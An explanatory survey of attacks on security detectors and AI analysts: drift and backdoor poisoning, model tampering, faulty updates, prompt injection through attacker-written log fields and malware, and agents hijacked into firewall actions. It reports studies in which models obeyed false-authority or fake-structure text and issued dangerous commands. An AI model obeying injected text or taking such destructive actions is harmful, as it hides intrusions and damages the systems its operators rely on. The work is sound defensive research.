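The detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 10 above its baseline, which starts at 100, so a reading of 150 would set it off. An intruder who wants to send 150 first sends 110, which the detector accepts, and the baseline rises to 101. The intruder then sends 111, and the baseline rises to 102. After forty such readings, each 10 above the current baseline, the baseline reaches 140, and the detector accepts 150 without ever having raised an alarm.

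This assumes that every reading comes from the intruder. If a share $\nu$ of them does and the rest stay at 100, the honest readings pull the baseline back down. Once it has risen by $d$, each false reading adds 1 and each honest one subtracts $0.1d$, so on average the baseline settles at

$$d = 10 \times \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An intruder who supplies half the readings can raise the baseline by only 10. Raising it by 40 takes 80% of them.

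*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derived a limit of this kind for a network detector and tested it with a real web-server exploit. To get the exploit accepted, the attacker had to shift the detector's idea of normal by 18% of the distance it tolerated. The theory predicted that this would take 15.2% of the traffic. In the simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. (The formula above gives 15.3%.)

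Industrial detectors often retrain in batches. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes that only readings that raised no alert enter the new training data, so the attacker has to work gradually. An attacker who doesn't know when retraining happens also has to repeat the false readings. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), the detector retrains on a mixture of old and new data, and the old data should slow the drift much as genuine readings do in the example.

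A defender can stop the drift by adding a second detector whose baseline stays frozen at 100. This detector raises an alarm at the intruder's second reading, 111. Alternatively, the defender can cap the total drift, for instance at 15 from the last baseline that a person approved. Both methods cause false alarms when normal behaviour really changes.

| Rule | Intruder sends the forty readings | Normal use rises gradually to 120 | Normal use rises gradually to 140 |
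|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift | 150 passes | Detector adapts | Detector adapts |
| Frozen reference at 100 | Alarm at the second reading | Constant false alarms | Constant false alarms |
| Drift capped at 15 | Nothing above 125 passes | 120 still passes | Constant false alarms |

Someone then has to decide whether to approve a new baseline, preferably using evidence from outside the detector, such as a record that the company installed a new backup system. If the cap renews every month without this check, the intruder can still reach 140 in the third month. Malware classifiers need regular retraining, so a frozen reference for one would soon be out of date.

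### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Many plants train a detector once, from an archive of past readings. The archive may contain an unlabelled attack, or one recorded with the wrong start time. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these errors affect eleven detectors, using data from the SWaT water-treatment plant.

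The detectors were supposed to learn only from normal readings. The researchers contaminated this training data in three ways: adding random attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal one, or adding noise to some of the normal readings. The amount of contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data, and the test data stayed clean. The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training and in the worst of the twelve contaminated conditions.

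| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 88% | 44% |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the training data are nearby | 88% | 22% |
| Angle-based | Angles to the ten nearest training readings | 87% | 20% |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 87% | 57% |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 85% | 20% |
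| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 81% | 75% |
| PCA | Fit to the main linear patterns in the data | 81% | 77% |
| Histogram | How rare each value is on its own | 77% | 76% |
| Cluster-based | Distance from the main clusters | 75% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 73% | 73% |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 73% | 60% |

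The detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours were among the best on clean data and the worst on contaminated data. Adding random attack readings equal to just 1% of the clean data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 85% to about 34%. If the training data contain five readings from an attack, another reading from the same attack has five close neighbours and looks normal. A few bad readings affect PCA less because it summarises the whole dataset.

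Stability isn't enough to recommend a detector, though. The isolation forest performed no worse when trained on corrupted data, but it missed 42% of attack readings even after clean training. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the SVM as a compromise, although both missed around 30% of attack readings.

The study probably overstates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors because, for every detector except the LSTM, the researchers divided the readings at random. An injected reading may therefore have come from moments before a test reading in the same attack, and a future attack would rarely match the contaminated data so closely. But they set every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which a plant with a contaminated archive might not have. The added noise did little harm, but they tested only one level.

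### Data that fit the wrong plant

Engineers can check training data for anomalies before using them, but an attacker may be able to alter the data without changing the result of the check. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues proved that this is possible in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (October 2026), for data that engineers use to design a controller rather than to train a detector.

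They assume that the plant follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $x$ is its state, $u$ the control input and $w$ random noise. The engineers don't know $A$ and $B$ exactly. Their anomaly score is the mismatch that remains when they choose the possible plant that fits the data best:

$$S = \min_{A_c,\,B_c} \sum_t \|x_{t+1} - A_c x_t - B_c u_t\|^2$$

with each error scaled by the usual noise. The attacker multiplies every state reading by the same matrix $T$. The false data then fit a plant with matrices $TAT^{-1}$ and $TB$ as well as the true data fit the real one. The score stays the same if $T$ preserves the scaled size of the errors and the engineers consider the false plant possible.

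The simplest such change reverses the sign of every reported level. Suppose $x$ is the height of a tank's water level above its target, $u$ is the water added, and the real tank follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. Adding 1 and then 2 gives levels of 0, 1 and 3. The attacker reports 0, −1 and −3, which fit $x_{t+1} = x_t - u_t$. The engineers conclude that adding water lowers the level, and build a controller that adds half a centimetre for every centimetre above the target. When the real tank is 1 centimetre too high, the controller raises it to 1.5 and then to 2.25.

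Tsuboi and colleagues simulated the attack on a standard model of a suspension system. With a controller designed from clean data, disturbances eventually shrank to 0.92 of their size at each step. With one designed from poisoned data, they grew by a factor of 2.67 at each step, and the anomaly score stayed near zero. An earlier attack that made changes of similar size caused disturbances to grow by a factor of 1.23 and produced an anomaly score of about 22,000.

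The study assumes a powerful attacker who knows the plant and the engineers' methods and can alter every state reading. The theorem also assumes that the engineers know nothing about $B$. An engineer who knew that adding water raises a tank's level would reject the reversed data. The controller remained stable when the researchers kept the changes small enough. The attack ends before the controller goes into service, so a comparison with fresh readings could expose the false model, though the paper doesn't test this.

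### Backdoors

Contamination of the kind that Ozbek and colleagues studied lowers a detector's general performance, so a test on clean data can reveal it. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger. It is harder to find because it has little or no effect on other inputs. For example, an attacker might add botnet connections of one unusual duration to the training data and label them harmless. The detector learns to treat that duration as harmless and later passes any attack that lasts exactly that long.

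In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) created working backdoors in a neural network by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training data, or one record in 100,000. The model's results on ordinary traffic hardly changed. Triggers based on timing, such as the total of the gaps between packets, worked at very low poisoning rates, while those based on packets per second needed more poisoned records.

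An ordinary accuracy test is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. If a share $q$ of the test inputs contains the trigger, the backdoor's response to it can change the measured accuracy by at most $q$, which is usually zero. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that backdoors in image classifiers worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images but reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. Checking the labels may not help either. In a "clean-label" attack on a malware classifier, which *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines, the attacker puts the trigger into harmless programs and labels them correctly, but the classifier still learns to associate the trigger with harmlessness.

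A defender can search for a backdoor's trigger. Spelter and colleagues changed one feature at a time and looked for the smallest change that made at least 80% of attack connections pass as harmless. This wasn't enough to identify a backdoor, because clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features. In one poisoned model, the feature with the backdoor ranked only 21st.

They therefore trained a second model on a small set of trusted data and looked for features to which the two models responded differently. The poisoned feature now ranked first in two of the cases they describe and second in another, behind an unpoisoned feature. A defender can then remove suspicious records and retrain, or disable the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. The method requires trusted data, and a trigger that combines several features may be hard to find by changing one feature at a time.

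Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest developer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ is computationally infeasible. For some kinds of model, even someone who can inspect the whole network and the random numbers used in training can't efficiently detect the backdoor. These proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on an attacker who controls the training, which is much more than adding a few records. But a buyer still can't rely on tests of a finished model to rule out every backdoor, and so also needs some reason to trust whoever trained it.

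### Tampering with stored models and settings

An intruder who can write to the computer that stores a model doesn't need to poison its training data, because they can change the model's parameters or replace the file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that such attacks are often more practical than mathematical ones. Some model formats also let a file run code when software opens it. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the public site Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding others a year later.

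Developers often compress a model before installing it on small devices, and compression can activate a backdoor that was inactive in the full version. They should therefore test the compressed model.

Changing a setting may be easier still. If a detector's scores run from 0 to 1 and someone moves the alert threshold from 0.8 to 1.1, the detector will never send another alert. The model still scores every file correctly, so testing the model alone would not reveal the change. An intruder can get a similar result by adding a folder to a scanner's list of folders to skip.

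### How far one update reaches

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file to its software on Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the file sent more than 8 million computers into a cycle of crashes and restarts. The fault was accidental, but an attacker who controlled the update channel could have reached the same computers.

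CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one new detection rule that had to check a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules and tests had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software had never had to read it. The program that checked new rules approved the file because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 inputs existed. The software then tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, which crashed Windows.

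The file contained behavioural rules, not a machine-learning model. CrowdStrike delivered its models with full software releases, which it tested on its own computers and then with early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rule files skipped these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats.

In November 2025, an accident disrupted a machine-learning model at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare's network receives a new file listing the model's features. A database change filled this file with duplicates and pushed it past a limit of 200 features. Some servers returned errors. Others gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors. At first, good and bad files alternated,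 and staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025).

In January 2026, attackers gained access to a regional update server for the antivirus program eScan and used it to distribute malware for about two hours, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) found attempted infections on hundreds of computers. The malware tried to exclude the main Windows and program folders from scanning. It also blocked further updates and changed the date of the last one, so that eScan looked up to date. Some customers had to get a fix from the vendor and install it manually.

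### Signing, staged release and rollback

A vendor digitally signs each update by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Customers' software can then check that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has changed it. The eScan malware had a fake, invalid signature, yet the antivirus program still ran it. A strict check would presumably have stopped it. But signature checks would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file, because it was genuine. They also do not stop a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data if the vendor unknowingly signs it.

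In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of customers and watches for problems before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8 million computers, about 80,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for its rule files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Releasing updates in stages delays protection for everyone in the later groups. Cloudflare says it needs to send out its feature file often and quickly because attackers change tactics quickly. Even a short automatic trial on a few servers might have caught its faulty file, since the errors appeared almost at once. Staging is much less useful against a backdoor, which causes no visible trouble until someone uses the trigger. A threshold that someone has raised slightly may also go unnoticed, because fewer alerts can look like a week with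 fewer attacks.

Cloudflare ended most of its outage by rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. At CrowdStrike, withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those already crashing. It took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows installations to come back online. The earlier version also has to be clean. If poisoned records entered the training data a year ago, last month's model may have the same backdoor, and retraining on the same data could recreate it. Developers therefore need dated copies of their data and settings as well as their models, with each record's provenance (who or what produced it, and which components it passed through). Even a clean old model will miss some of the malware that appeared after its training.

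## Language models that read evidence written by the attacker

A company that installs a clean model from a trusted vendor may still have little control over what the model reads. In a security operations centre, attackers write much of that text because the logs record what they send.

The web server in the first example logs each guessed page address exactly as the attacker typed it. It also logs the user agent, a line that identifies the browser but that the sender can set to anything. Records of failed logins contain whatever username the attacker tried, and network records contain whatever site names an infected machine looked up. Any of these fields can hold a sentence addressed to an AI assistant, and a sensor that is working correctly will pass it on word for word.

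Such a record is accurate, not a falsified input, so it would pass every check on signatures, clocks and agreement between sensors. Making the server drop strange-looking requests wouldn't help, because those are the ones an analyst most needs to see.

Attackers who use web pages or documents for prompt injection have to plant their text somewhere and hope that an assistant opens it. When the assistant reads logs, they can skip this step, because the same request can carry both the attack and an instruction to ignore it. Logs also have drawbacks for the attacker, because many fields are short, the software that stores them may cut or rewrite them, and an outsider usually can't see the assistant's conclusions.

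### Forty-eight tests on one small model

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measures how far such text can mislead an assistant that only gives advice. The paper assumes an outside attacker who can send traffic to public servers and knows that a language model reads the logs, but doesn't know the model's instructions.

The researchers tested how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified log entries, summarised them and recommended a response. For each task they generated 200 entries, 120 from attacks such as password guessing and database break-ins, and 80 harmless. They added one piece of text to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an attacker could control.

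The added text took one of four forms:

- a plain command to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from the SOC's administrator
- a false structure, which imitates the end of the log entry and continues with a finished verdict
- a command disguised as encoded data

Pandey and Bhujang tried each form on all three tasks under four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. With no defence, the model received the fields as plain text. The simplest defence marked where each field began and ended and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Of the other two, one combined this marking with a filter that replaced suspicious phrases, and the other combined it with a rule that forced the output into one of a few prepared forms.

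An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, recommended doing nothing, or wrote a summary that omitted the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict. The table shows the success rates for the two forms that worked best.

| Task and added text | No defence | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
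| Classification, false structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, false structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, false structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The plain command never changed a classification, though it misled the model in up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Commands disguised as encoded data failed every time. Those failures serve as a rough control. The model labelled none of the 120 attacks benign when the added text had no effect, so the text almost certainly caused the errors in the table.

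Summaries were probably the easiest target because the model has more to decide when it writes one, including which evidence matters and what to leave out. According to Pandey and Bhujang, the misleading summaries almost never contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that searched for the label would miss nearly all of them. But the one misleading summary they print does call the entry benign, so it is unclear how they counted.

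Fixed outputs had an odd effect on classification. They raised the success of false authority from 15% to 33%, compared with marking alone. The researchers suggest that a model with only two choices defers more to the supposed administrator. Their method allowed three labels, however, and they didn't test the explanation. (With 120 entries per condition, each rate is uncertain by up to about 9 percentage points, so smaller differences in the table may be chance.)

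Averaged over all 48 conditions, the attacker's success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marking, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages give the two forms of text that hardly ever worked as much weight as the others. An attacker who used the best form for each task would succeed 68% of the time with no defence, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed outputs. On that measure, the filter is slightly better than fixed outputs, and both rates are well above the averages.

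The study also shows how quickly such results go out of date. The researchers built a simple program to imitate a language model, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real model's rate was zero. GPT-4o-mini was itself old by 2026, so its weakness to false authority may not carry over to its successors. The log entries were synthetic, and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing a result.

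### When an attacker needs one success and when they need many

The seriousness of a success rate depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an intrusion leaves $n$ log entries, the assistant judges each one separately, and the added text works with probability $s$ each time. If the results are independent, then

$$P(\text{every entry passes}) = s^n, \qquad P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-s)^n$$

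An intruder who leaves five entries hides all of them only 15% of the time at the 68% rate, and 0.4% of the time at the 33% rate. A defender who investigates whenever any entry looks malicious therefore has a large advantage over an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

The advantage shifts to the attacker if one success is enough, for example when the attacker wants the assistant to blame an innocent user or disclose something in its answer. Even a success rate of 8.4% per attempt gives a 58% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

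Real results won't be independent, because wording that fools a model once will often fool it again. This makes it more likely that every entry passes, and less likely that an attacker whose first attempts failed will eventually succeed. The formula also understates the risk for an assistant that reads many entries in one prompt, since text in one entry may change how the model judges the others.

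### Other models and other logs

Later experiments give very different success rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained hostile text. They counted an attack as successful if it hid activity, created false alarms, extracted information or took over the output. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%.

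They also split hostile text across several log entries. A filter that examines each entry separately finds only harmless-looking fragments, but a model that reads the entries together can combine them. This attack worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) put hostile text in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models that could run repair commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Llama 3.3 still ran it in 30.0% of trials when instructed not to carry out any fixes. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five open models that summarised security logs, and attacks succeeded in 362 of 2,250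 runs (16.1%).

These rates aren't directly comparable, because each study used its own hostile text and its own definition of success. Shah's rate of zero is encouraging, but it covers only 32 attack texts written in advance and counts only exact commands. Even if a model doesn't run a command in a log, it may still write a misleading summary of that log.

Most of these tests also give the hostile text directly to the model, whereas in a company it first passes through software that splits, shortens and stores the logs. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, traces injected text through a real enterprise pipeline to find which fields deliver it intact and which AI agents it can steer. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and misuse of the agents' tools as possible effects, but gives no success rates. It separates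 realistic effects from theoretical ones, a distinction researchers can't draw from laboratory success rates.

### Malware that addresses its analyst

Malware authors have started to put similar text in their programs. A malicious file is also evidence written by the attacker, and analysts now often ask language models what suspicious code does.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a program that someone anonymously uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The program contained a plain command to forget all earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the command. The program seemed to be an unfinished prototype. For instance, it printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and it set up resources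 that it never used.

The malware in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) is much more capable. It can steal browser data and a copy of the Mac's password store, and it gives its operator remote control of the machine. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 false system messages about expired credentials, full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures, formatted to look like an analysis tool's own messages. An AI agent that treated them as real might respond as if its session had broken down and stop before finishing the analysis.

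SentinelLABS infers this aim from the text and doesn't report a test in which an agent gave up. None of the static scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file at the time, but conventional scanners don't follow instructions written in English, so this isn't evidence that the messages worked.

In a third case, from June 2026, the software security company Socket detected malicious Python packages in a campaign called Hades. According to Endor Labs, another security company, the main file was over five megabytes long and opened with 99 lines of comments, which a computer skips when it runs the program. The comments contained false system instructions and material about nuclear and biological weapons. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's explanation that this text could make a model refuse to continue, become confused or reach a verdict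 before it got to the malicious code.

Another company, StepSecurity, read the same comment as an instruction to declare the package clean. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) cites this reading and lists the false verdict as "observed". But the researchers observed only the instruction in the file, and Zscaler doesn't identify a scanner that followed it. The only reported sign of an effect is in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, which describes a user who gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model and received a message that the chat had paused. The article calls this test unscientific, and a paused chat doesn't show that a scanner would let malware through.

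| Malware | What the added text seems designed to do | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Produce a clean verdict | Failed on both models tested |
| Gaslight | Make an AI agent abandon its analysis | No reported test |
| Hades | Trigger a refusal or a clean verdict | One informal report of a paused chat |

All three cases prove that malware authors are trying the method, but not that it has defeated a deployed product. Socket points out that ordinary detection methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the code does, still work on the Hades files.

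A refusal is harmful only if the software around the model treats it as a pass, which is a fail-open design. Zscaler recommends that a scanner send any file it refuses to analyse for a further check instead of clearing it. The attacker's text then draws attention to the malware. Someone could exploit this rule by putting the same text in thousands of harmless files to keep analysts busy, but a simple search for the repeated text would let analysts deal with most of those files together.

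### Why there may be no complete fix

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a name. Careless software inserts that text into its own command, and the database runs the attacker's command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database can never run a name as a command.

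A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Labels and training can make the model more likely to treat some tokens as data, but nothing in how it works enforces this. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted component that an outsider may always be able to trick into misusing its position. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

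This argument is about guarantees and doesn't imply any particular success rate. A model could lack an enforced boundary between instructions and data and still resist 999 attacks in 1,000. The argument isn't a proof either, and its wording is cautious ("may never"). Someone could refute it by building a model that keeps the two apart by design.

Even that would only partly solve the problem for a SOC. A model that never obeyed anything in a log would still have to use the log as evidence, including any false note written to persuade it that the security team had approved a scan. Pandey and Bhujang think false authority worked because it changed how the model weighed the other evidence. A human analyst could make the same mistake. The remedy is to check who wrote the note, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't do that.

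### Marking, filtering and fixing the output

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on the same model, Qwen3-4B. The tests use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, travel, banking and chat messages, and the data contains hostile text meant to redirect it. The table shows averages over five kinds of attack, all written in advance. The paper's own defence, also called PIPETTE, retrains the model.

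| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Marking the data | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after the data | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Isolation (CaMeL) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
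| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Marking did little here, and almost nothing against attacks that imitated the format of a conversation with the model. Those attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time with marking and 46.2% without it. The log tests had a similar pattern. In classification, marking was much more effective against false authority than against false structure. An attacker who can imitate the marks can make data look like something other than data. Software can prevent exact copies of the marks by altering any that appear inside a field, but the model may still respond to a rough imitation.

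David C accepts that marking can make attacks harder but is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. PromptGuard, a learned filter, has the same weakness in a milder form. It stopped every attack of two simple kinds but let through 31.2% of attacks that mentioned the agent's tools by name.

Filters also have a drawback that matters more in security than in office work. The ones He and colleagues tested discard the whole document when they find something suspicious, which explains why agents protected by PromptGuard completed so few tasks under attack. In a SOC, the discarded document would be the log entry that recorded the attack, so an intruder could erase evidence by adding an obvious injection to it. It makes more sense to use the filter as another detector that keeps the original entry and raises an alert. These alerts should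 rarely be false, because few legitimate visitors put instructions for an AI analyst in a web address.

Restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs limits what a successful attack can do. A model that can only choose among three labels can't leak a password or write a persuasive false account. But an attacker can still make it choose the wrong label, which is enough to hide an intrusion.

Isolation is the closest of these defences to the database solution. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. Because the plan is fixed in advance, hostile text can't add an unauthorised action to it. A fixed plan is less flexible, though, and an investigator often has to read the last result before deciding on the next search. Isolation also doesn't protect the verdict. If the plan is to ask the second model whether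 an entry is malicious and close the alert if it isn't, false text in the entry can still produce the wrong answer.

### Training a model to resist

Developers usually harden a model through adversarial training, in which the model trains on hostile text that an attack program has found to work. He et al. found that training on more of these successful attacks can produce a weaker defence.

Researchers compared two attack programs on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, but on only 11 of 40 against the other. Training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three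 of the four set-ups they tried.

Their explanation is that an attack program earns a reward for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it. Thousands of versions of one trick teach the model to resist one trick. PIPETTE therefore adds a reward for new techniques,

$$r = \Phi\,(1 - E)$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the techniques already in the collection explain it. A reworded attack has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing. Another language model assigns the score, and the researchers haven't checked its judgements against those of people.

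The second part of PIPETTE teaches the model to check, before it acts, whether the latest data contain an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the developers know which text is hostile. They compare how likely each word of the model's response would be if the model were told to ignore that text and if it were told to follow it, and they reward the words that are more likely in the first case. This helps the model learn to carry on with its task, whereas simpler training can teach it to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

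Attacks written in advance almost never worked against the trained models. In a harder test, an attack program could rewrite its text up to 248 times for each of 40 tasks, learning from every failure.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | With an earlier training method | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

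OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS 20B to give the developer's instructions priority over other text, but the attack still succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks before PIPETTE and on four afterwards. This is a large improvement, but it also illustrates the NCSC's point, because a persistent attacker still got through on every model in the table.

The tests may make the defence look weaker or stronger than it is. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the rates apply to known weak points. But the attack program ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues say a larger budget might achieve more. They also trained each model only once, so they didn't look for weaknesses that the training might have introduced.

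An outsider attacking a SOC would struggle to repeat the 248 attempts, because each one depends on seeing how the model responded to the last. David C recommends that defenders log enough detail to notice such failed attempts. But an attacker who can buy the same product, or run the same open model, can practise in private and send only the text that worked.

It is also uncertain how well PIPETTE would protect a triage assistant, because He and colleagues tested agents that carry out office tasks. The check on planned actions works well when an attacker uses hostile text to trigger something the user never wanted, such as a bank transfer. But a triage assistant's user has asked it to label alerts, and "benign" is a permitted label. A wrong "benign" label would pass the check, so protection would depend on the model recognising the hostile text.

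For this reason, Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the assistant to name the specific fields that support a benign verdict, and having software record where each field came from. A program can then reject any verdict that depends on a claim of approval in a user agent, which the sender writes, and accept one supported by an entry in the company's own list of authorised scans. The program does not have to determine whether the text looks like an injection, but this approach works only if intruders cannot write to the list.

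## Automated responses turned against the defended system

A defence that can block addresses or shut down machines can itself cause damage, even when its verdict is right. A false "benign" label can hide an attack, but it doesn't change anything on the network. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, considers an agent that finds data leaking out through the DNS server, which looks up site names for the whole company. Blocking that server would stop the leak but also cut off internet access for almost everyone there.

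A wrong verdict does not cause this kind of damage if the assistant can only write it in a report. A defence therefore needs separate checks on its conclusions and its actions.

### A forged alarm

Suppose an office has 300 computers that connect to outside networks through a single gateway. An intruder who controls one of the computers causes a burst of failed logins that are logged under the gateway's address. The triage assistant classifies them as password guessing from that address and makes all 300 computers block it, which cuts the office off from outside networks.

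The assistant was allowed to change a firewall, so the intruder, who was not, only had to give the assistant a reason to change it. This makes the assistant the kind of confusable deputy that David C warned about. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes agents that operate live infrastructure as ideal for this kind of abuse.

Ordinary access controls don't catch the attack, because nobody exceeds their permissions. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) gives the example of an agent on a shared supercomputer whose user belongs to two projects. The user asks why a job failed in project A, and text in a log leads the agent to read project B's files. The operating system records a permitted user reading permitted files. The agent has gone beyond its task, but the task usually isn't recorded in a form that software could enforce.

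Undoing the damage can be harder than causing it. If the assistant runs on a server outside the office, its order to remove the block has to pass through the gateway that the computers are now blocking. Someone may have to visit the computers to remove the block, unless each one removes it automatically after a set time.

### What agents did when they could act

Nguyen (2026) calls this kind of attack "actuator hijacking" and reports what may be the first full demonstration on a deployed system. In that system, a language model read the logs and sent orders to firewalls with no person in between. The attacker had no access to the security team's tools and could only cause activity that a monitored machine would log. The attack caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, including one in which the system blocked its own network gateway. With Nguyen's full defence, which restricts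 where the details of an order may come from, the attack failed in all eight scenarios.

Eight scenarios with one model and one installation can't give a precise rate. Even if the defence let through 30% of attacks, eight independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time. The count of zero also includes only actions that got past the final check, so the model may still have proposed harmful actions that the check blocked.

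In LogJack, the April 2026 test of eight models described earlier, Shah intercepted the models' commands instead of running them. The test measured how often a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the one planted in the log, and how often the model issued any dangerous command, such as a change to access rights. Ten harmless logs served as a control. The table shows the results when the models had permission to investigate and fix problems.

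| Model | Planted command, exactly | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
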